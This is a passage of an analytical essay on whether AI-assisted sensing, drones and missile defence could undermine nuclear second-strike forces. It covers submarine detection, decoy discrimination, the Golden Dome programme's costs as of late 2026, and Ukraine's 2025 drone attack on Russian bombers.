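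A disarming strike on China's launchers would need a 99.92 per cent success rate. To be 95 per cent confident that its search system had reached that rate, an attacker would have to find about 3,700 launchers in a row, even if every search were independent. About 30 finds in a row would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that the system missed fewer than one in ten. A state could therefore have good evidence that its system was accurate enough for damage limitation long before it had good evidence that it was accurate enough for a disarming strike.

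Even if passes are frequent on average, a few gaps in coverage could be long enough for crews to move launchers. Researchers would also need to know the longest gaps over each region and the share of launchers that crews could move during them. They would need records of how long the system could follow a launcher during a real dispersal before losing it.

Even a good result would leave an attacker in some doubt because, as Fetter and Sankaran point out, states may not practise with all their countermeasures in peacetime. Russia and China could test their own forces too, by buying commercial radar images of their exercises and checking how many launchers ordinary software finds. If it found many, their crews would need better ways to hide, but finding few would be only weak reassurance because American military sensors may be much better.

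## Can AI find missile submarines?

An attacker that had found every missile truck on land would still have to find the submarines. Trucks mostly keep to roads, which satellites can photograph. A submerged submarine can move in any direction, and the water above it blocks most of the signals a satellite could detect.

### Why the sea hides submarines

Most radio and radar waves fade almost as soon as they enter seawater, and light does not go much farther. Low-frequency sound can travel hundreds of kilometres, so navies rely mainly on sonar. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. Active sonar sends out a pulse and picks up the echo, so it can detect even a silent submarine. But Pimpale estimates that long-range active systems reach roughly 50 to 100 kilometres, and a submarine can detect the pulse from much farther away and avoid the sonar.

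Sound also bends and scatters differently from place to place. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reports that background noise in the deep South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. It also cites a Chinese naval estimate for the Miyako Strait near Okinawa, which is about 250 kilometres wide. American sonar towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine there at only 1 to 6 kilometres, and a fast one at up to 49. Missile submarines patrol slowly, and they are so quiet that a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

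Stefanick estimates how long a search could take under conditions that favour the hunters. Ten American attack submarines look for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea. The hunters detect everything within 10 kilometres, raise no false alarms and meet no opposition. They also know which fifth of the area each boat is in, so two hunters can search for each one. Moving at 10 kilometres an hour, the two would sweep 400 square kilometres an hour and cover their boat's 600,000 square kilometres in about 63 days.

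That would be enough if the boat stayed still, but a moving boat can move into water the hunters have already searched. The chance of having found it after t days is then about 1 − e^(−t/63), which reaches 95 per cent after about six months. The chance of having found all five boats is about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after six months. American missile submarines can hide in an area at least ten times as large, so finding them would take at least ten times as long.

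### What better software could add

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said the most plausible way AI might help is by combining sonar with magnetic detectors, satellite radar, intercepted messages and reports from spies, and picking out faint patterns that people miss. Underwater drones would then patrol the ocean in coordination with the satellites.

In Stefanick's example, software that doubled the hunters' detection range would cut the search from six months to three. Software that learned enough from past patrols to rule out nine-tenths of each boat's area would cut the original six months to less than three weeks, but a crew can make such predictions unreliable by choosing its route at random. To finish in a day, the hunters would need nearly 200 times the original search rate.

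False alarms also limit how well AI can find submarines. A sensor searching the sea has to classify signals as submarine or noise thousands or millions of times an hour. At a million classifications an hour, even one false alarm per million would produce 24 false contacts a day. Tracking software joins contacts into routes, and false contacts can form routes that look real. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power.

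AI could keep a system below that threshold by recognising more of the false contacts, if something in the sensor data distinguishes them from submarines. Stefanick found that neural networks did best when researchers combined them with knowledge of ocean physics, but their performance still fell when the signal was weak compared with the noise. The US Defense Department cleared his article for release in February 2024, so newer software may do better than the programs he reviewed, but his point about weak signals would still apply because it concerns the data rather than the program.

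### Wakes, lasers and magnetism

Pimpale thinks satellites could solve the search problem because they can cover the whole ocean, even when no one knows roughly where a submarine is. He relies on radar that detects a submarine's wake and lasers that detect its hull.

A moving submarine disturbs the water, which can change how the surface reflects radar. American and Soviet scientists studied this effect from the 1970s. Stefanick quotes a 2017 simulation by two Chinese researchers, Liu and Jin, who found that radar could identify a wake in the right conditions. But the chance of detection "decreases dramatically" if the submarine is slow or deep, if the wind is strong, or if the radar is far away relative to its speed, as it is on a satellite. Missile submarines on patrol are both slow and deep. Stefanick knows of no evidence that satellite radar could find them reliably without many false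 alarms, and Pimpale himself expects radar to threaten Russian and Chinese submarines in shallow water more than American ones.

Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, works even if the submarine is still. Pimpale says it can detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface, and in his longer post he mentions a Chinese effort to reach 500 metres. That would be very hard. If clear water removes 2 per cent of the light in each metre, the echo from 500 metres is about 180,000 times fainter than the echo from 200 metres, before counting the spread of the beam.

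Even a lidar that reached a depth of 200 metres would have trouble covering the ocean. Stefanick calculates that a satellite would need about 2,000 pulses a second, and about 2 kilowatts of laser light, to hit a submarine three times as it passed overhead. Each beam would search only one narrow line. With lines 100 metres apart, close enough to cross most submarines, searching 10 million square kilometres of ocean would mean scanning 100 million kilometres of line. A satellite flies about 600,000 kilometres a day but would spend only about 2 per cent of the day over the right area, so a daily search would take roughly 8,000 satellites with one beam each. Extra beams would reduce the number of satellites, but each beam would need another 2 kilowatts.

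Clouds also block lidar, and Stefanick reports that they cover 50 to 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Pimpale replies that an attacker could wait for clear weather. If each of six scattered boats had a 40 per cent chance of clear sky above it, all six would be under clear sky on about one day in 250. Waiting would work better against China than against the United States, because China's boats are closer together and would share the same weather. But the Yellow Sea, where boats can never be deeper than about 140 metres, has silty water as well as cloudy skies.

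Neither method works through sea ice. The U.S. Naval Institute (1985) reported that the head of the US Navy expected the Soviet Union to keep its missile submarines under the ice as a reserve.

Magnetic detectors can sense a submarine's steel hull, but only from about a kilometre away, according to Stefanick. Some researchers claim 6 kilometres for new quantum sensors. Because the magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, a detector with six times the range would need to sense a field 216 times weaker, and it would pick up more decoys and natural disturbances. These detectors can help a hunter confirm a contact, but they are of little use for searching an ocean.

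Pimpale also suggests detecting neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor gives off and no shield can stop, though he calls the idea a wildcard. Researchers recently detected reactor neutrinos using only 3 kilograms of target material. But the number of neutrinos reaching a detector falls with the square of distance, so a detector 10 kilometres away receives a millionth of what it would at 10 metres.

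### Underwater drones

A satellite might locate a submarine for a moment, but an attacker would need to know where it would be when the weapon arrived. Pimpale estimates that a one-megaton nuclear depth charge could destroy a modern missile submarine within about 3.6 kilometres. A submarine moving at 9 kilometres an hour would cover that distance in 24 minutes, and a fleeing one would take much less time. He therefore thinks underwater drones would have to follow the submarines. He sees making the drones autonomous as the main obstacle and expects AI to make this easier.

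Stefanick also expects autonomy to improve greatly in 20 years, but he thinks energy and communication are harder to solve. Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy estimated that a large drone with an improved power system could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, or 560 kilometres at 19. It could run for about twelve days at the lower speed or little more than one at the higher, while a missile submarine can stay at sea for months. Diesel engines would extend the range but make too much noise. A drone with a small reactor would need the same quieting as a modern submarine and would cost nearly as much.

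Following a submarine quietly is also difficult for a slow drone. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so the drone has to manoeuvre and take bearings from several positions without falling behind. Several drones could share their bearings, but the submarine might detect the signals they send each other.

A fresh drone could relieve each one that ran low on power, but nobody would know in advance where the submarine was going, so the attacker would need drones throughout the patrol area. If drones can signal over 10 kilometres, Stefanick calculates that covering 10 million square kilometres would take one in every 10-by-10-kilometre square, or 100,000 on station at once. Many more would be in transit or under repair. He considers a 10-kilometre range generous, because a signal that carried so far would probably be loud enough for the submarine to notice.

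The number of drones needed depends heavily on how far they can signal secretly. If they could do so over 100 kilometres, 1,000 would be enough. Rubin, a Russian design bureau, advertises a drone that can relay messages from a submarine to a satellite. If a trailing drone could do the same without being detected, the attacker would need only enough drones for a replacement to arrive in time. Better communications would therefore help the attacker more than better autonomy, although the drones would still have to keep up with the submarine.

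### The American advantage in the Cold War

The United States once overcame many of these problems. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green argue that American efforts to track submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War achieved "important and under-appreciated success". A review for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online scholarly forum, quotes their claim that the United States "invested massive resources into intelligence capabilities for a first strike".

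Early Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges, so boats from northern Russia had to reach the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which gave the US Navy its first opportunity to find them. The Navy put microphones on the seabed there, using a deep layer of water that carries sound for hundreds of miles. Aircraft and attack submarines then went to the rough positions the microphones gave. According to the Submarine Force Museum, the Navy also developed intelligence sources to detect boats as they left port, including ways to locate radio transmitters. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, later said that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

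The advantage didn't last, because Soviet submarines became quieter and longer-range missiles let them stay near home, where the water was too shallow for the deep sound layer to help track them. The United States still followed many of them in the 1980s, but Pimpale thinks it can no longer track Russian or Chinese submarines with high confidence. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its former lead in quietness.

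Long and Green's history is strong evidence against the idea that submarines are safe by nature, but weaker evidence that a disarming strike would have worked. Nobody tested the Navy's count in a war, and the Navy had overestimated its advantage. A senior intelligence official told the Submarine Force Museum's source that Americans had expected to win easily under the sea. From the late 1970s, the United States obtained secret sources showing that it would lose more submarines than it had thought, and it had to rewrite the war plan. In 1985 the Navy secretary, John Lehman, still announced that attack submarines would go after Soviet missile submarines "in the first five minutes of the war".

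### Open ocean or defended waters

American missile submarines can sail directly from their ports into the Atlantic or the Pacific and disappear, so the United States can leave them largely unescorted and use the rest of its navy elsewhere. Stefanick calls the submarines "essentially invulnerable" at sea. The Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy* warns that China's anti-submarine forces are improving, but those forces would have to search tens of millions of square kilometres far from home.

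Russia and China cannot rely on the open ocean in the same way. Their ports are close to American allies, and sensors in the Norwegian Sea and the straits around Japan might detect their submarines on the way out. Both mostly keep their submarines in nearby seas they can defend, which strategists call bastions. Russia probably uses the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and China is thought to use the South China and Yellow Seas.

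A bastion is a smaller area to search, but it is dangerous for the hunter. While an American attack submarine looks for a missile submarine, the defender uses seabed sensors, aircraft and drones to look for the attack submarine. If both searches are random, the chance that the defender succeeds first is its detection rate divided by the sum of the two rates. A defender with four times the hunter's detection rate would find the hunter first 80 per cent of the time. If the missile submarine's crew suspect they are being followed, they can also lead the follower past a sensor. The defender can add minefields, and decoys that play recordings of real submarines.

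AI may help the defender more than the attacker in these waters. Sensors that stay in one place for years can collect a lot of good training data on local noise and the defender's own boats. An attacker far from home would have much less of this data.

Missile submarines are more exposed when they leave port. A hunter waiting outside can follow one from the start of its patrol without having to search for it, and Stefanick thinks this is the most plausible way to threaten them. He quotes James Fanell, a retired Navy intelligence officer, who told Congress in 2018 that American submarines should follow every Chinese nuclear patrol because nobody could be sure of finding the boats once a crisis began. China has only six missile submarines, so this would be feasible in peacetime if the hunters could stay undetected. But the United States had about 50 attack submarines in 2022, down from 96 in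 1985, and AI can't quickly increase that number. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would need many of them to fight Chinese ships and protect its own.

Stefanick concludes that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable retaliatory forces "over the next 20 years and beyond". He expects new sensors and drones to protect submarines near home before they can threaten submarines far away. Winter-Levy makes the same forecast but cites Stefanick for it, so the two judgements are not independent.

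The forecast depends partly on an assumption that China, Russia and the United States will improve their technology at a similar pace. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right in that case, but argues that AI could put one country many years ahead. He estimates that the leader could make its rival's submarines visible enough to be vulnerable within two to four years, while designing and building new submarines would take at least five to seven. Before those were ready, the defender could add decoys and seabed sensors, or keep its existing boats deeper and slower.

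### Six boats at sea

Suppose a country has six missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. The attacker's chance of destroying all six is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. In the other 47 per cent of cases, at least one submarine survives with its missiles. If the chance against each submarine rises to 99 per cent, the attacker destroys all six 94 per cent of the time.

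Even a 90 per cent chance of success is hard to achieve, because the attacker has to find the boat, track it and hit it. If each step works 97 per cent of the time, the chance of completing all three is 91 per cent. A 99 per cent chance requires each step to work about 99.7 per cent of the time.

Sending more boats to sea in a crisis would help the defender. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each boat would have a 28 per cent chance of destroying all of them if twelve were at sea, compared with 90 per cent against Britain's one boat at sea.

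As with mobile launchers, attacks on several submarines could fail together. If the defender's jamming spoiled the attack on all six boats at once, a 90 per cent chance of destroying each could mean a 90 per cent chance of destroying all six and a 10 per cent chance of destroying none.

### Testing the claims

A navy could run the same kind of trial as for mobile launchers by hunting its own missile submarines on normal patrols. The searchers would have to give the position of every boat to within 3.6 kilometres at random times. That would be much harder than finding each boat at some point during its patrol.

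Pimpale's claims about radar and lasers need to be tested against submarines at patrol depth and speed, in ordinary wind and cloud. A test of drones would have them follow a submarine for a whole patrol, including several handovers, without its crew noticing. An attacker would need about 300 independent successes in a row to be 95 per cent confident of a success rate of at least 99 per cent. If a rival's fleet made 20 patrols a year and each counted as one test, that would take 15 years.

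Navies would keep most of the results secret, but a change in how they operate might give outsiders a clue. If the United States began keeping its missile submarines in guarded waters near home, for example, that would suggest the Navy had lost confidence that it could hide them in the open ocean.

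## Could missile defence stop the missiles that survive?

An attacker that missed a submarine or a few mobile launchers could still try to shoot down their missiles. No country can do this reliably today. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) found that the United States had spent about $400 billion on missile defence over more than 65 years, and that none of the resulting systems had proved effective against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles. But a defence that would fail against an enemy's whole arsenal might still stop most of the few missiles left after a first strike.

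### Why the remnant is easier to stop

Suppose a country's missile defence can engage ten missiles at once and destroys 80 per cent of those it engages. The table uses these invented figures to show how the defence would perform against attacks of three sizes.

| Missiles the enemy launches | Destroyed | Get through |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8 | 292 |
| 30 | 8 | 22 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 |

As Pimpale puts it, the stronger a country's missile defence, the less thorough its first strike has to be. A defence that destroys eight missiles is almost no help against an attack by 300, but it matters a great deal to a country that has struck first and destroyed 290 of them. Ten missiles would be left, and the defence would stop all but two. Without the defence, the attacker would have to destroy 298 of the 300 to face only two in return.

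A surprise attack would also make the victim's retaliation easier to intercept. Surviving crews might fire at different times, without coordination, and the attacker would have its radars and interceptors ready. *Golden Dome* (Lamb and Grego, 2025) reports that Israel, the United States and their allies stopped 70 to 80 per cent of Iran's medium-range missiles in 2024, when they had warning and time to prepare. A country that starts a nuclear war would have more warning and more time. But intercontinental warheads are much faster than Iran's missiles, and letting a fifth of them through would be a catastrophe.

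The argument is weaker if a submarine survives. War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* estimates that one Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads. The defence in the table would destroy eight of the missiles, and the other eight would deliver about 50 warheads.

A rival can't rule out that a defence would be used against its surviving missiles just because the owner built it for something else. War on the Rocks puts a limited strike by Russia or China, meant to coerce the United States, at a dozen missiles carrying 60 warheads. A first strike could leave Russia or China with about the same number, so a defence big enough for the limited strike is also big enough for the surviving missiles. The Society's panel said that a defence against nuclear missiles gives decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect, but starts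 to affect rivals' decisions immediately. The panel accepted that governments might think even a limited defence made a pre-emptive attack easier, but did not study that question.

### What AI could add at each step

An intercontinental missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. Its warheads then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes and spend less than a minute falling through the atmosphere. To stop them, a defence has to detect the launch, track what the missile releases, tell warheads from decoys, assign interceptors and hit the targets.

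Satellites already detect launches by the heat of the exhaust. AI could identify the type of missile sooner and reject more false alarms, but it would save only seconds. It would also improve tracking only a little, because a coasting warhead follows a predictable path, like a thrown ball. Better prediction would help more against warheads that manoeuvre.

Telling warheads from decoys is much harder. There is no air in space to slow a light balloon decoy, so it travels alongside a heavy warhead. The defence must look for small differences in temperature, wobble or radar reflection, and the attacker can hide these by putting the warhead inside a balloon too. Air resistance separates the light decoys from the warheads when they re-enter the atmosphere, but by then an interceptor has to be very close to the warhead's target. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that machine learning could combine data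 from several sensors to recognise the warheads in time.

Assigning interceptors means deciding how many to fire at each object and how many to hold back for a second attempt. Ordinary software can do this for a few dozen objects, and AI might do it better for thousands. In the final seconds, an interceptor must steer itself into an object it is approaching at about ten kilometres a second. Better image recognition on board could help it choose the right object from a cluster. Winter-Levy also thinks AI could help discover materials for lighter and more agile interceptors.

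### Ten warheads among 90 decoys

In a hypothetical attack, ten warheads fly among 90 decoys. If software correctly identifies 80 per cent of the decoys, the defence has ten warheads and 18 decoys left to shoot at, or 28 objects instead of 100.

The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors, and each has about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. Suppose it spreads them as evenly as it can over the remaining objects, and that each shot succeeds or fails independently.

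| How well the software sorts | Objects to shoot at | Warheads that get through, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 100 | 7.6 |
| Removes 80% of decoys | 28 | 3.1 |
| Removes 80% of decoys and one warhead | 27 | 3.6 |
| Removes every decoy and no warheads | 10 | 0.3 |

If the software wrongly discards one warhead here, only about half a warhead more gets through on average, because the defence was already short of interceptors. The mistake matters more when interceptors are plentiful. With 112, the defence could fire four at each of the 28 objects, and on average only 0.4 warheads would get through. If the software had discarded one warhead, the average would be about 1.4, and extra interceptors could not bring it below 1.

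The software therefore has to recognise warheads very reliably as well as reject decoys. If it has a 5 per cent chance of discarding each warhead, the chance that it keeps all ten is about 60 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of keeping them all, it can discard only about one warhead in a hundred. A more cautious setting would discard fewer warheads but leave more decoys to shoot at.

Sorting warheads from decoys this well would hardly matter in a full attack. If 1,000 warheads flew among 9,000 decoys, the same software would still leave 2,800 objects for 44 interceptors. Better software would matter far more against the few missiles that survived a first strike, which is the case that worries a rival.

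### Learning from an enemy's tests

Software needs examples of decoys to learn to recognise them, and Winter-Levy points out that rivals have every reason to hide theirs. A country mostly sees an enemy's decoys when the enemy tests a missile, which may happen only a few times a year. In June 2024 North Korea claimed to have tested a missile carrying three warheads and a decoy. Even a successful test would have provided only one example for training American software, and video released by South Korea's military suggested that the test had failed.

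The enemy can also corrupt the data. If it expects the United States to watch a test, it can make the warhead wobble or heat up differently than it would in a war. Software trained on the test would look for the wrong signs. The enemy could design new decoys after the training and never fly them where anyone could see them.

Copies of enemy decoys, like copies of an enemy's command network, reflect only what engineers already know or guess. A country would need about 300 trials to be confident that its software discarded fewer than one warhead in a hundred, and it could not run them because they would require the enemy's real warheads and decoys.

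According to War on the Rocks, the existing ground-based system has had few tests, all scripted for success, and none included realistic multiple warheads or sophisticated decoys. The Society's panel expected American defences to remain weak for 15 years, even against North Korea. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disagreed when the panel published the first edition of its report.

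A government can also misjudge how well its defence worked in a war. Lamb (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal*, recalls that President George H. W. Bush claimed the Patriot system had intercepted 43 of 45 Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Lamb, who chaired the Society's panel, says there was no clear evidence that it had intercepted any. The aircrews hunting the Scud launchers on the ground also overestimated their success. Leaders who believed both sets of reports would have thought they could destroy most of an enemy's launchers and then intercept almost every missile fired from the rest.

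### Hitting the missile before it releases decoys

A defence could avoid the decoy problem by hitting a missile while its engines are still burning. The missile is then large and bright, and its warheads are still attached. But Lamb and Grego estimate an interceptor would have only about 100 to 200 seconds to reach a missile rising from North Korea, so it would have to be launched from nearby. Ships and aircraft can't get close enough to missiles fired from deep inside Russia or China, so the interceptors would have to be based on satellites.

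Satellites in low orbit can't stay above one place, so most of them are out of range at any moment. An interceptor flying at four kilometres a second travels 400 kilometres in 100 seconds, so it can cover about half a million square kilometres, or roughly a thousandth of the Earth's surface. Keeping one satellite, on average, within range of any given launch site would therefore take about 1,000 evenly spread satellites. With 200 seconds to fly, about 250 would be enough, because the number needed falls with the square of the flight time.

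Published estimates of how many interceptors it would take to stop one missile differ mainly because they assume different amounts of time:

- Lamb and Grego report that at least 1,600 would be needed against four liquid-fuelled North Korean missiles launched together, or 400 each. The system would have to fire automatically, with no check that the threat was real.
- Todd Harrison, a defence analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, estimates 950 per missile, according to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Could Cost $3.6 Trillion* (2025). This fits his estimate, reported by Scientific American, that about 1,900 would keep an average of two interceptors over every point on Earth.
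- Lamb, in *The "Golden Dome"*, a 2026 talk, put the number at 4,000 for one solid-fuelled missile and 40,000 for ten, with 30 seconds to assess the launch.

Solid-fuelled missiles burn out sooner than liquid-fuelled ones, so stopping them takes more interceptors. North Korea's solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds, compared with about 289 for its liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15.

AI could help most with the decision to fire. In the example above, spending 30 of the 100 seconds on checking would leave 70 for the flight and roughly double the number of satellites needed. Software that decided in a few seconds would avoid that increase, but it would have to distinguish a missile from a rocket carrying a satellite, with almost no time for a person to intervene. Lamb warns that so much automation makes mistaken interceptor launches more likely. An enemy could also launch cheap rockets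 to draw interceptors away from real missiles.

These estimates assume that the missiles are launched together from the same area. Ten surviving Chinese launchers could be thousands of kilometres apart, so their missiles would face different satellites. A constellation designed to stop ten missiles from North Korea might therefore be able to engage more than ten launched from scattered sites in China. Chinese planners could also work out from its orbits that it could reach Chinese launches. Satellites pass only over latitudes up to the tilt of their orbits, so a constellation meant for North Korea might never cross the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, but it would pass over most of China.

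### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence of the whole United States against missiles of every kind, from any enemy. The United States had previously relied on deterrence against Russia and China and aimed its missile defences at smaller threats. The order covered interceptors on land, at sea and in space, and the programme soon became known as Golden Dome. Trump said it would cost $175 billion and, according to PBS News' *Trump's Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), expected it to be "fully operational before the end of my term", in January 2029.

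The plan has since become more modest. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs the programme, described two stages in September 2026. The first, due by 2028, would mostly connect systems the military already owns, and is meant to deter a limited attack by a "rogue nation" or a strike aimed at killing America's leaders. The second, due in 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons. Guetlein puts the cost at about $185 billion through 2035.

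There is a good argument for defending American leaders against a missile strike, because they have less reason to launch on warning if they are harder to kill in the first minutes of a war. Supporters also point to new threats. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* argues that Russia and China are fielding hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles while the United States has very few interceptors to protect its territory. But Russia and China have to consider that the same interceptors could be used against their surviving missiles after an American first strike.

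The Pentagon has kept Golden Dome's full design secret, so the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of policies for Congress, had to create its own design to fit Trump's order. In May 2026 the CBO estimated that this design would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the largest part is $743 billion for 7,800 interceptors in orbit, enough to fire two at each of ten missiles. Each satellite would cost $22 million and last about five years, so the United States would have to build roughly 30,000 over the 20 years. The design also includes four sites with 48 ship-type interceptors each and 35 regional sites with shorter-range ones.

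Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO's Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate* reports that the Pentagon disputes the figure. The CBO thinks part of the gap between their estimates may be because the Pentagon is planning something smaller or paying for some of it from other budgets. More ambitious designs would cost more. Harrison's most expensive version would cost $3.6 trillion over 20 years. *Missing the Mark* (2026), by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that opposes the programme, cites an analysis in which a robust set of space interceptors alone could cost more than $6 trillion.

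In the CBO's design, the interceptors in orbit alone would cost about $74 billion for each missile they could engage. If a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of a rival's missiles, the rival would have to build 20 more for one to survive. At an assumed price of $100 million each, those 20 would cost $2 billion, so the United States would spend 37 times as much as the rival. AI would have to cut the American cost by about 97 per cent, with no change in the rival's, for the two sides to spend the same.

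Companies are now testing parts for the space interceptors. The Space Force awarded contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to 12 companies and plans flight demonstrations in 2027. At the end of November 2026, CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* reported the results of the first milestone, which tested early software and propulsion. The Pentagon dropped SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems from the contest to write the satellites' control software, and Booz Allen Hamilton and Firefly Aerospace from the contest to build the firing technology. SpaceX is still competing on hardware.

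A lack of money may stop Golden Dome before technical problems do. Congress had provided about $22.9 billion for it by April 2026. For 2027, Senate appropriators cut the administration's request from $17.5 billion to $9.4 billion, according to the Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations*. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says that Democrats, who have doubts about the cost, will take control of Congress in January. It also says that General Michael Guetlein, who leads the programme, won't go ahead with space interceptors unless he can get them at an acceptable price.

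### Weapons built to go around a defence

Rivals have to plan years ahead, so they may respond to a planned defence even if Congress never funds it. The Congressional Budget Office concluded that the strategic effect of the system it designed would depend on how an enemy perceived it. Russia or China could overwhelm the system with the forces they have now, but might still build more to be sure of keeping that ability.

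Russia and China have objected to Golden Dome on grounds close to the argument that defences could stop the missiles left after a first strike. In a joint statement in May 2025, they called the programme deeply destabilising and complained that the United States was denying the link between offensive and defensive weapons. They also objected to its work on destroying missiles before launch, an ability Trump's order had requested alongside the interceptors. China's foreign ministry separately accused the United States of seeking absolute security for itself at the expense of others and urged it to drop the plan. These statements are partly propaganda, since both countries have missile defence programmes of their own, but the link between offensive and defensive weapons is real.

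Russia's complaint is older. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only limited defences against long-range missiles, so that neither would build more missiles to overcome the other's defences. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. In 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from its description of the attack that American defences should be able to stop. When President Vladimir Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons in March 2018, he described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the treaty.

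Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone that Russian television revealed in 2015. Putin announced a successful test of it in October 2025. An interceptor built to hit objects in space could not stop it, and Trump's missile defence order covers missiles, aircraft and aerial drones, but not torpedoes.

Burevestnik, another of the 2018 weapons, is a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. It can fly low for a very long way and approach from a direction that American radars don't watch. After a series of failed tests, one flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours in October 2025, according to Valery Gerasimov, Russia's chief of the general staff. That is about the speed of an airliner, so fighter aircraft could shoot the missile down if a radar found it.

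These weapons solve only part of Russia's problem, because they have to survive the first strike before they can get around the defence. Russia has very few submarines that can carry Poseidon, and an attacker would try to sink them along with the missile submarines. But once launched, the weapons wouldn't need to be fast. A drone that reached New York two days after the war began would still destroy the city, and an American leader would have to consider that loss before striking.

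The Society's panel lists other ways to get past a missile defence, including glide weapons that manoeuvre in the atmosphere, warheads that travel partly in orbit and short-range missiles fired from ships near the coast. Winter-Levy thinks a state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy territory, as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia to attack its airfields. Devices already in place would escape both the first strike and the interceptors. But their owner would have little control over them, and if the enemy found one in peacetime, it might treat the discovery as the start of an attack.

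## Do AI gains on the conventional battlefield threaten nuclear forces?

Armed forces want AI mainly for conventional war, but such a war could create nuclear risks in three ways. Conventional weapons could destroy bombers, launchers or submarines that carry nuclear weapons. An attack on a satellite or radar that serves both conventional and nuclear forces could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. And one side could lose so quickly that its leaders use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat.

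Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, doubts that states can keep conventional and nuclear war separate. Aircraft carriers, command groups, submarines and many missiles survive by moving, and he thinks AI combined with drones and space sensors can now track them. He expects the new technology to "unavoidably spill over into nuclear forces". It may take a long time to threaten submarines and well-hidden missile trucks, but bombers parked at a known base are much easier targets.

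### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases as far away as Siberia with small drones whose pilots steer by video. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), by the defence intelligence company Janes, reports that Ukraine's security service planned the operation for 18 months. It smuggled drones and explosives into Russia, packed them into wooden containers and sent them by truck to places near the bases. The containers' roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out. An attack on another base failed because the explosives went off on the way.

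The Security Service of Ukraine claims in its official account, *June 1, 2025*, that 117 drones destroyed 41 aircraft. Janes compared video of the attack with satellite images taken before and after, and found much smaller losses.

| Aircraft | Role | Destroyed | Damaged | Possibly damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-95MS | Long-range bomber | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Tu-22M3 | Intermediate-range bomber | 4 | 1 | 5 |
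| A-50 | Radar aircraft | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| An-12 | Cargo aircraft | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 12 | 2 | 8 |

*Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) gives the same count of destroyed aircraft and reports that American officials estimated "around 10". Ukraine also claimed to have hit Tu-160s, Russia's other long-range bomber, but Liang found no evidence that it destroyed any. Even if every aircraft in the table was a real loss, the total would be 22, little more than half of Ukraine's claim.

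Ukraine may have exaggerated for publicity, so the gap doesn't prove that its commanders misjudged the attack. But outsiders took days to check the damage. TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) explains that cloud cover delayed the work, and some of the clearest satellite images date from 4 June. A state attempting a disarming strike would need to know within minutes which weapons it had missed.

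The attack did little harm to Russia's ability to retaliate. The seven Tu-95MS bombers were about a tenth of Russia's long-range fleet and might have delivered about 20 of the 200 or so nuclear weapons at Russia's bomber bases, or roughly 1 per cent of its deployed warheads. OSW, a Polish research institute, also counts the intermediate-range bombers and puts the loss at nearly 10 per cent of the air force's long-range strike potential. The attack did not touch Russia's missiles in silos, on trucks or at sea.

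AI seems to have played a small part in the attack. Ukraine's security service said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads exploded automatically at the target. TWZ could not confirm this. Janes identified the control software as a program that can fly a drone to preset points and send data over mobile phone networks, and thinks the operators probably steered the final approach by hand. Drones can follow preset points without AI, so AI was probably a backup against jamming.

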